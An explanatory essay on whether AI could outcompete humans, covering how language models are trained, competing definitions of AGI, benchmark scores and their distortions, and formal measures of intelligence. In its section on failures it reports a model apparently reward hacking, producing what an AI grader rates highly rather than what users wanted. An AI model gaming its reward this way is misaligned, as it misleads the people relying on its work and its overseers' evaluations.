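# Could AI Outcompete Humans in General Intelligence, and Do Current Systems Lack Adaptable Intelligence?

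## The claim and how today's AI systems work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks, though authors disagree on whether it must be able to do the tasks or to learn them. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses every human at nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition comes from a petition against developing it, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but researchers, company heads and politicians argue about whether such machines would displace people and how far the systems now on sale are from becoming them.

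Two claims recur in that argument. The first is that AI could produce machines that surpass humans in general intelligence and then outcompete them, which means gaining resources, work or control at humans' expense. The second is that today's machines do many tasks well but lack adaptable intelligence, the ability to become competent quickly, and from little experience, at a task they have not been prepared for. Sceptics often use the second claim to answer the first, but both could be true.

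### A species that outcompetes humans

In September 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, described advanced AI as a potential "new silicon species", according to Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a 'New Silicon Species', Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026). Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) reported that he also criticised the AI company Anthropic in a personal essay for treating AI like an ethical human, which he thinks could lead to technology nobody can control. The same month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, wrote of "a new artificial species of superintelligences". The word "species" is loose here, since machines do not reproduce and inherit as organisms do.

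The worry that AI could outcompete humans is older than today's systems. In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (The New Daily, 2014). He was answering a question about a revamp of the equipment he used to communicate, which involved a basic form of AI, according to Imperial College London. He argued that a full AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

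Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Machines can have general intelligence.
2. Their general intelligence can exceed ours.
3. The more intelligent party wins the competition that matters.

Hawking assumes premise 1 when he refers to "full" artificial intelligence, gives the redesigning as his reason for premise 2, and applies premise 3 in the last clause. His conclusion depends on all three premises, so refuting any one of them would defeat the argument.

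*We won't ever be silicon slaves, insists an AI expert*, a reply to Hawking, disputes premise 1, arguing that there are strong grounds for believing that computers will never replicate all human cognitive faculties. Premise 1 may be true even if that is right, because AGI as defined above has to match people on tasks, and a machine might do that in some other way, without a faculty that people use. To refute the premise, the critic would have to name tasks that no machine can do without the missing faculty, and show that there are enough of them to matter.

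The usual support for premise 2 comes from the statistician Irving John Good, who in the 1960s described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* retells his argument. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, leading to an "intelligence explosion". But Good's definition starts with a machine already ahead of every human, so his argument explains how that lead would grow more than how machines would first get it. Scientific American suggests one way they could. Current models already take in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they can keep track of far longer stretches of it while they work than a person can. A model that combined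 this speed and memory with merely human reasoning might be superhuman from the start.

Premise 3 is the least technical of the three and perhaps the easiest to accept without scrutiny. A chess program can beat every living player without taking anyone's land or salary, so the premise depends heavily on which competition "matters". It also assumes that the machines themselves are competing with humans. That is not obviously the case in Kokotajlo's warning, where he imagines that companies succeed in controlling their AIs and the new species obeys a tiny handful of people. Most humans would still lose out, but to the other humans who own the machines. By contrast, Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, tells CBS News that an unfettered race to build superintelligent robots would more likely than not end with humans losing control.

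### What current systems may lack

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's AI systems "are nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". According to the Scientific American article, these systems might lack the flexible reasoning that lets a person learn in one field and apply the lesson in another. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says the development to watch for is AI that can "learn independently and then act on that new knowledge".

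Even if Mitchell is right, premises 1 to 3 could still hold, because they concern machines that someone could build, while she is describing those companies have built so far. In 1900 nobody had flown an aeroplane across the English Channel, but it was already true that an aeroplane could cross it, as Louis Blériot showed nine years later.

Whether a lack of adaptable intelligence in current systems counts against premise 1 depends on its cause. If engineers have not yet fixed some known defect, the lack affects only when general intelligence arrives. If the lack results from the way developers train language models, premise 1 could still be true of machines with a different design. Premise 1 fails only if the lack is inherent to all computers. Evidence that today's models do badly on unfamiliar tasks does not by itself show which of these causes is responsible. Evidence that they handle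 such tasks well would support premise 1 but not affect premise 3.

### How developers train a language model

Most of the dispute is about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further by reinforcement learning. The leading ones at the end of 2026 are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. All three came out between 9 and 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

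A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. Layer after layer, the network multiplies these numbers by its weights and adds the results. A large model has many billions of weights. The output is a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a sentence, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

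At the start the weights are random and so is the output. In the first stage of training, pre-training, a program feeds the network passages from a huge collection of text and checks, at each position, how much probability the network gave to the token that really came next. Writing $\theta$ for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, training lowers the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

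This sum is small when the network gives high probability to what people wrote. After each batch of text, the program calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the sum, and moves the weight slightly that way. For example, a network that gives a high probability to "Lima" after "the capital of Peru is" gets a smaller sum than one that does not. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments build up a great deal of usable knowledge without anyone entering rules of grammar or facts about Peru.

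Pre-training rewards resemblance to existing text. Reinforcement learning rewards success. The model produces its own answers $y$ to a problem $x$, something gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, and the weights shift so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The aim is to raise the average score,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly or a sum is correct, so the system doesn't need an example answer to copy. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, learned only this way. It used no data from human games and played itself millions of times, according to Scientific American. Developers of language models combine the two methods. One result is the reasoning model, which generates a long stretch of working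 before it gives an answer. Customers typically use such models for harder problems that take longer, according to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*.

This history makes it hard to judge whether a task is "unfamiliar" to an AI system. A task that is new to the user may closely resemble thousands of examples in the training text, or problems that the developer set during reinforcement learning. Outsiders seldom have access to the training text or those problems.

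### Fixed weights, changing context

When training ends, the developer normally freezes the model's weights and releases it. After that, according to a lawyer's opinion column in Mint, the documents users supply and the preferences they ask it to remember do not become part of the model. For example, according to TecAdmin, Claude Fable 5.2 has a knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training material stops) of June 2026 and was released on 9 November. Its weights do not include anything that happened between those dates, and they never will.

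Developers have practical reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after release. They test the model for dangerous behaviour beforehand, and the Mint column points out that the results apply only to the model as it was when tested, so they would go out of date if the weights kept changing. Many customers also share the same weights, so a change that suits one would affect all the others. Further training can also damage what the model learned earlier, including its safety guardrails. The columnist guesses that concern about safety is probably all that keeps companies from selling models that continue to learn, but this may be too simple, because damage to earlier skills is also a technical obstacle.

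The context does change during use. It consists of the instructions, documents and earlier conversation that the model can draw on while it works, and its maximum size is called the context window. Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, which is very roughly 700,000 English words, and Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for Gemini 4 Neon, a faster relative of Carbon.

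A model can do a kind of learning from its context without any training, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user types three words of an invented language with their translations, and then a fourth word built on the same pattern, the model may well translate the fourth. In the notation above, the probability of an answer $y$ is $p_\theta(y \mid c)$, where $c$ is the context. In-context learning changes $c$ but leaves $\theta$ as training set it, so the model loses what it learned about the invented language when the context is cleared.

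A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that runs code, and software, called a harness, that connects it to them. The harness assembles the context, checks the output for tool requests, carries them out and adds the results to the context for the next round. It may also keep notes between sessions. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes how a user can connect several computers to one of OpenAI's "dots", always-on assistants in ChatGPT, and have it test a new app on a second machine and send back screenshots of the result. The same model may perform much better in one harness than in another, so claims about what "the model" did often describe the model and harness together.

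People compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some consist of exam questions or puzzles, while GDPval, which OpenAI uses, consists of tasks from various occupations. Others combine many tests into one number, like the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Benchmark scores measure task performance, meaning how well a system does the tasks, regardless of how it became able to do them. They are also only a partial guide to usefulness. OpenAI's economists compared gains on GDPval with changes in how business customers used its models, and they concluded that the gains partly explained those changes but that other causes also contributed.

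### A new employee and a model at the same desk

A hypothetical small freight insurer has its own claim codes, an ageing manual and several unwritten habits. On Monday, a new clerk starts at the claims desk, and the firm sets up a language model for the same work in a harness with access to the same files. Neither has done this job before.

The clerk and the model both settle the first claim correctly. The clerk spent the morning on the manual, while the harness placed all of it in the model's context in a moment. The supervisor still learns little about how either would cope with something unfamiliar, because good work on the first claim can come from long preparation as easily as from quick adaptation. The clerk may have spent ten years at a rival firm with almost the same codes, and the model's training text may have included hundreds of insurance manuals.

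The manual omits the rule that water damage at one particular port requires a second signature, and by Thursday the supervisor has corrected both the clerk and the model on it several times. We can judge whether they have learned the job by how many corrections each needed before the mistake stopped, which is adaptability in the sense used here, and by whether the lesson lasts. The clerk will probably still remember the rule in March. The model can follow it while the corrections remain in its context, but a new session starts with the same weights and an empty context, unless the harness has saved a note and puts it back. *AI #197*, an issue of thezvi's weekly AI newsletter, quotes advice to people who set up such systems to ask what information and tools they would need if they "just woke up with zero memory".

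How much this difference matters is debatable. If the notes are complete and the window is large enough, the supervisor may never notice a difference between a clerk who remembers and a model that gets a reminder every morning. But some of what a good clerk learns is hard to write down, such as a feel for which invoices look wrong. The Mint column describes a similar case in a law firm, where lawyers now give documents to a general-purpose model and hope each time that their harness will steer it to the right outcome. A model capable of continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill during use without losing what it had, would instead adjust its weights in response to every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes to an associate's draft.

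In May the clerk notices that most disputed claims go back to one badly worded question on the form. She rewrites it, and the number of disputes falls. She has improved on the job, using a useful method that nobody had given her. If the model had proposed the same change, the supervisor would have been just as pleased, but before calling it innovation, a researcher would have to rule out that the fix was in the training text. This is harder to check for a model than for the clerk, because an interview about her previous jobs might settle the matter, while the training text contains more documents than anyone can read.

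The insurer may not care about any of this when it decides whom to keep. If claims seldom change and the model costs a tenth of the clerk's salary, the model's performance on Monday could be enough for it to replace the clerk, even if it only ever learns about the port from a note.

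## Task performance: what current systems can do and where they fail

The freight insurer cared only about how well the work was done. Several well-known definitions of AGI apply the same standard to work or thinking in general, regardless of how a system acquired the ability. If these definitions are right, people can find out whether AGI exists by giving a system enough tasks and grading the results.

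### Definitions built on performance

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), objects that some tasks require intelligence but have no clear price, such as those that involve emotional intelligence. It also says that a definition should not depend on deployment. The law may keep a system out of a job it could do, and it would be odd to say that the system becomes more intelligent when the law changes.

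Their own scheme has two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who are literate in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The examples in this table are theirs, from 2023.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
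|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

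A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. This level is the closest to what most people have meant by AGI. The ChatGPT of September 2023 met that standard for short essays and simple code but not for mathematics or factual accuracy, so it ranked one level lower. Morris and colleagues did not settle which tasks count or how many a system must pass. They expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, because no person does everything well either.

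Although their scheme is about performance, it requires the tasks to include learning new skills, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. It therefore treats adaptability as another kind of performance.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing list of tasks. It requires an AGI to have the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The list covers ten domains, worth ten points each, and comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over more than a century by studying which test results correlate.

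| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating items in mind | 2 | 4 |
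| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one has just learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, each worth a certain number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for working out what other people believe, and one each for planning and adaptation. A grader tests the model on tasks of each kind, decides which ones it can do and adds up the points. Because the questions aren't fixed, graders can use the best tests available at the time, but two graders may reach different totals.

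GPT-5 got no points for adaptation. The example task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which subjects have to work out the rule for sorting cards when they are told only whether each choice was right. This skill is close to the adaptable intelligence that sceptics say current systems lack, but it accounts for one point in a hundred, so a system could score 99 without it.

The total is the sum of the domain scores, so a strong domain can make up for a weak one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, would give GPT-5 a 0 because it scored 0 on memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system with 90 points but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the individual domain scores along with the total.

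How much an empty row matters depends on whether other abilities can stand in for the missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutions "capability contortions". For example, developers use a large context window in place of memory and a search engine in place of accurate recall. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these workarounds are inefficient and break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That would be a failure of performance that anyone can test for. But on tasks where the workarounds are good enough, a definition based on performance gives no reason to mark the system down for using them.

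The much-quoted 57% is the score of GPT-5, a model from 2025. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, so the models now on sale have no official score. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that ordinary research and engineering will close most of the remaining gap.

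Google DeepMind researchers have since proposed a different measure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). They also use ten headings, but theirs include attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. They would give the system and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, then report the percentage of those people the system beats under each heading, rather than award points. They consider existing benchmarks insufficient for producing such a profile, with large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

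These schemes also differ in which humans the machine has to match. DeepMind's 2026 standard, from Burnell and colleagues, uses a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, while its 2023 standard, from Morris and colleagues, uses people who have the skill in question. A program that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers would do well by the 2026 standard and badly by the 2023 one.

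### What the systems can do

Progress has been steepest in mathematics. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check. The best models at the time solved under 2% of it. Epoch later added a harder set, Tier 4. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the second version of Tier 4, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The two scores come from different sets of problems, but the later set is harder, so the real improvement is if anything larger than the figures show. Some users' experience fits the score. One user quoted by thezvi had worked on a mathematics project with another model for two months before the newer GPT-6.2 Astra finished it.

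OpenAI's other figures for GPT-6 Astra vary widely. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive cybersecurity, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests software engineering and system administration through typed commands. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which requires carrying a business process through several applications. Yet thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper sibling of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 82% at operating a web browser in a test by the company Browser Use.

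The percentages have no common scale, so they don't show that models are twice as good at mathematics as at office work. Each depends on how hard the benchmark's makers made the questions, and a benchmark for office work could consist entirely of easy tasks such as renaming files. Comparisons with people who did the same tasks would be more informative, which is why Burnell and colleagues insist on them.

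Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with humans at persuasion by having 900 people debate short propositions online, some with another person and some with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were about 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those details, it did roughly as well as people. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 27 points out of 100 for general intelligence, so a system can surpass people in one valuable skill long before it is generally competent.

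### How METR measures long tasks

Most benchmark questions are short, while most jobs involve long stretches of connected work. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures models by the length of the tasks they can finish. Its researchers record how long skilled people take over tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They run a model on the same tasks several times each and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. In a simple form the curve is

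$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and the researchers choose $h$ and $k$ to fit the results. At $t = h$ the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It refers to human working time, and the model itself may need much less.

A model with a one-hour horizon fails half the time on hour-long tasks, so it cannot do an hour's work reliably. When METR introduced the method in March 2025, it put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, at just under an hour for 50% success and about 15 minutes for 80%. Those numbers fit $k = 1$, which reduces the formula to $p = h/(h+t)$. If the curve held that far out, 99% success would require tasks about one hundredth as long as the 50% horizon, or little more than half a minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

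Which of these figures matters depends on how easily a mistake can be found and corrected. A model that succeeds half the time may be good enough for a programmer who can test its program in seconds and run the model again if it fails. The same model is of little use to an accountant who would have to redo the whole tax return to find an error.

The method works poorly when a model completes nearly all the tasks, as the strongest models now do. Suppose that a suite has twenty tasks of the longest length, eight hours for a person, and that a model completes 18 of them. With $k = 1$, a success rate of 90% at eight hours implies a horizon of 72 hours. If the model completes 17, the horizon drops to about 45 hours. A single task changes the result by more than a day, and both horizons are far longer than any task tested. METR needs much longer tasks to measure such models, and these are expensive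 because someone has to spend days or weeks on each one to establish the human time.

Even a precise time horizon would apply only to certain kinds of work. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and most are scored automatically. In ordinary office work, people can spend much of their time finding out what the task is.

### Where the systems fail

GPT-6.2 Astra seems particularly weak at finding out what its task is. Thezvi says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and he thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a known hazard of reinforcement learning, because the model learns to follow the score wherever the score differs from what the developer intended.

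The evidence here is mainly users' impressions. Every, a company of about 30 people, tried GPT-6.2 Astra on its own work, and nobody who tested it switched to it. The staff found that it stopped too soon when they asked for a complete piece of software, and that its writing had got worse. Other users whom thezvi quotes call it the smartest model they have worked with, often after giving it mathematics or other logic-heavy problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do to make the new models "nice to work with". Happy and unhappy users agree about where the model is strong, so the pattern probably reflects more than taste.

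A new model can also be worse at some tasks than the one it replaces. According to Live Science, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the firm's combined index, and scored lower in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Astra is also the model that scored 98% in mathematics. A person who can do research mathematics can nearly always follow a long document, so a high score in one field is weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person.

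Current AI systems have failed most starkly at complete projects. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, contains 240 jobs that freelancers had already done for pay, including product animations, architectural plans and small video games. Reviewers compared each AI system's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's files. The best system at the time, an agent called Manus, passed on 2.5% of the jobs. Many of the rejected files were incomplete, corrupted or of poor quality.

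That result is more than a year old, so we can infer little from it about how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would score. It is still a reason to be careful about predicting job performance from test scores, because the systems that failed nearly every freelance job were doing well on examinations in the same months. A product animation requires dozens of things to go right in one set of files, and the client won't pay if only most of them do.

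### What distorts a score

A benchmark can mark correct work as wrong. A well-known case is SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and requests from public Python projects. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 of the problems. They flagged 61% because the tests might reject a valid solution, and 38% because the description was too vague to work from. OpenAI kept 500 problems and called them SWE-bench Verified.

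Even with better problems, scores may overstate a model's ability. The projects and their programmers' eventual repairs are public, so the model may have been trained on the solutions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions, since a model that relies on memory should do worse on the new wording. Burnell and colleagues prefer unpublished tests, with an independent body to audit the results.

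Developers can also raise a score without any leak. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, accuse OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", which means running a test repeatedly with small changes to the prompt, the harness or the computing power and reporting the best result. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will on average be about three points above the mean. Reuel and Hardy base their suspicion partly on changes to published figures. Live Science reports that after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the model's published hallucination rate, the share of answers with invented claims, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back to 4.2%.

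How a model is tested can change its score by far more than a few points. Artificial Analysis put the same model's hallucination rate at 51%, while OpenAI put it at 4.2%. The two presumably asked different questions and counted different things, so both figures may be right, but a customer who saw only one would not expect the other. Changing the harness also raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%.

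Some of these distortions make models look worse than they are and others make them look better, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The most trustworthy comparisons use private questions, test every model with the same harness, and are run by an evaluator that doesn't sell any of the models. Few of the scores in the launch announcements meet all three conditions.

### Has AGI arrived?

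When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would look back on around that time, and perhaps on that model, as the moment AGI was created. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has also claimed that AGI is here. Both men's companies profit from the idea. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sensibly argues that a financial interest in a definition does not make it false, but does make it less suitable as a public standard.

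Some researchers who don't sell AI products have also made this case. In *Nature* in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued that language models already have general intelligence. They say general intelligence requires breadth and depth of ability, but not perfection, mastery of every field or likeness to a human mind, because otherwise individual people would not qualify either.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates the arrival even earlier. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas regards generality and level of intelligence as independent, so that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig argued that predicting the next word requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and that a model that learns to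 do it can then do things nobody directly trained it for. Morris and colleagues accept the point about generality but reply that a system also has to perform well. A model's generality is of little use if it attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models and a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, answered Brockman on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and probably a real advance, but said that nobody outside knew how robust its abilities were. He expected it to do best where a computer can verify the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The later complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra fit that prediction fairly well, though they concern a different version. Marcus also wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the ten tasks in a bet he had made with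 Miles Brundage at the end of 2024.

Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first. His objection concerns how the model learned, which a performance-based definition like OpenAI's does not take into account. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, finds that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster. This is hardly an objection under a performance-based definition, which requires AGI to match people but not to exceed them. He would have a stronger objection if he could name tasks that he can do and Astra cannot. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, suggests some candidates, including novel research and leading a company, where he judges AI to be still weaker than human experts.

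People can agree about nearly everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. Aguilera Briones used several definitions of AGI to assess the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He found that the claim passes if the definition only counts performance on tasks. It fails on the levels of Morris and colleagues, the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, and definitions that measure how efficiently a system learns. Under OpenAI's economic definition, it remains undecided until someone shows that the systems can replace workers. He did all the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so another person scoring newer models might disagree with some of these results.

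Brockman's claim is limited to "many" tasks. AGI in the sense of matching humans on most or all cognitive tasks is a stronger condition, and no one has tested a current model on anything close to a representative sample of the cognitive tasks people do. Performance on mathematics and short, well-specified jobs with checkable answers supports Brockman's claim, but performance on long projects and vague instructions, which make up a great deal of paid work, counts against it.

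### A chess engine and a table of answers

Stockfish, a chess program, beats every human player but can do nothing else. Morris and colleagues class it as Superhuman Narrow AI, and it meets none of this section's definitions of AGI because it lacks breadth. But a company could add breadth piece by piece. It could combine Stockfish with a program for Go, another for tax returns and so on, until it had ten thousand specialist programs and a switch that sent each request to the right one. If the ten thousand tasks covered most paid work, and the programs did them well without supervision, the bundle would fit the wording of the AGI definition in OpenAI's charter. It would still be unable to do any task outside the list, just as Stockfish cannot play draughts.

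Current language models resemble the bundle a little, because they use calculators, search engines and other programs for tasks they do poorly. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its tools, since customers will use it that way. They admit that the model's intelligence then depends on the harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Unlike the bundle, whose switch can only match a request to its list, a language model can write a new program when none of its tools fits.

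The philosopher Ned Block devised a more extreme case in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined a machine that an interrogator questions for an hour to decide whether it thinks. Its builders have already written down every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins exactly as the present conversation has and types out the next line. It would do as well as a person under any questioning that fits into the hour. Block thought it obvious that the machine has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to the people who wrote the conversations.

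If Block is right, good performance alone is never enough for intelligence, because the inner process matters too. This would probably not trouble Morris and colleagues, who define AGI by capabilities rather than processes and leave the question of whether machines think to philosophers. An employer or a regulator might take the same attitude to Block's machine because, at least for an hour, its effects on the world would be those of something intelligent.

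Adding tests of learning does not rule out the machine either. The interrogator can spend twenty minutes teaching it the rules of an invented language and then ask for a translation, but the list already contains that lesson and the correct reply. The difference becomes visible only after the hour is up, because the list has no replies beyond that point.

The usual objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. If the interrogator speaks 30 times and has 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from each time, the machine's list needs $1000^{30} = 10^{90}$ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Block replied that the machine only has to be possible in principle, since his argument concerns what the word "intelligence" means. That seems fair as a reply about meaning, but the arithmetic is still useful for understanding actual machines. A language model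 has billions or perhaps trillions of weights, far too few to store such a list, so a model that answers a wide enough range of new questions must be working out at least some of the answers.

A system could pass a single benchmark by looking up stored answers, since a test with 500 problems needs a table of only 500 rows. A model that saw the answers in training may have memorised something close to such a table. There are many possibilities between that and a system that could handle any problem. For example, a model might have learned several thousand types of problem and recognise each one when it is presented differently. Two models at different points on this range can get the same score, and the difference between them will appear only when they are tested on a type of problem that neither has met.

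## Generality: whether any intelligence, human or machine, is general

Agüera y Arcas's contrast between a pocket calculator and the first language models distinguishes the range of tasks a system can do from how well it does them. "General" refers to the range, so a machine can improve enormously without becoming more general, as chess programs have done since the 1990s.

It is less clear how much breadth is enough. The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues come from research on human abilities, so people are almost bound to do well on them. A list based on bats' abilities would include echolocation, on which most humans would score zero. To find out whether people are general, and not just good at human tasks, we would need a standard that isn't based on human abilities.

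### A measure over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and then acts. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will learn to guess something else. Most games, exams and jobs fit this format. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

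$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\mu$ is a single environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
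- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The environments in $E$ need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives those four numbers for $k = 1$ to $4$, and then gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for 10 as part of intelligence, so they want a measure that rewards it.

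Suppose only two environments exist. In the first, an agent has two buttons and earns a small reward each time it presses a different one from last time. The second is chess. A simple learner works out after a few presses that it should alternate the buttons, but it loses every game of chess. A chess program wins every game but keeps pressing the same button. The complexities of these environments are invented, and real ones would be much larger.

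| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.1** | **about 0.001** |

The learner scores about a hundred times as much as the chess program. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a very basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have worked. Their reason is that Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

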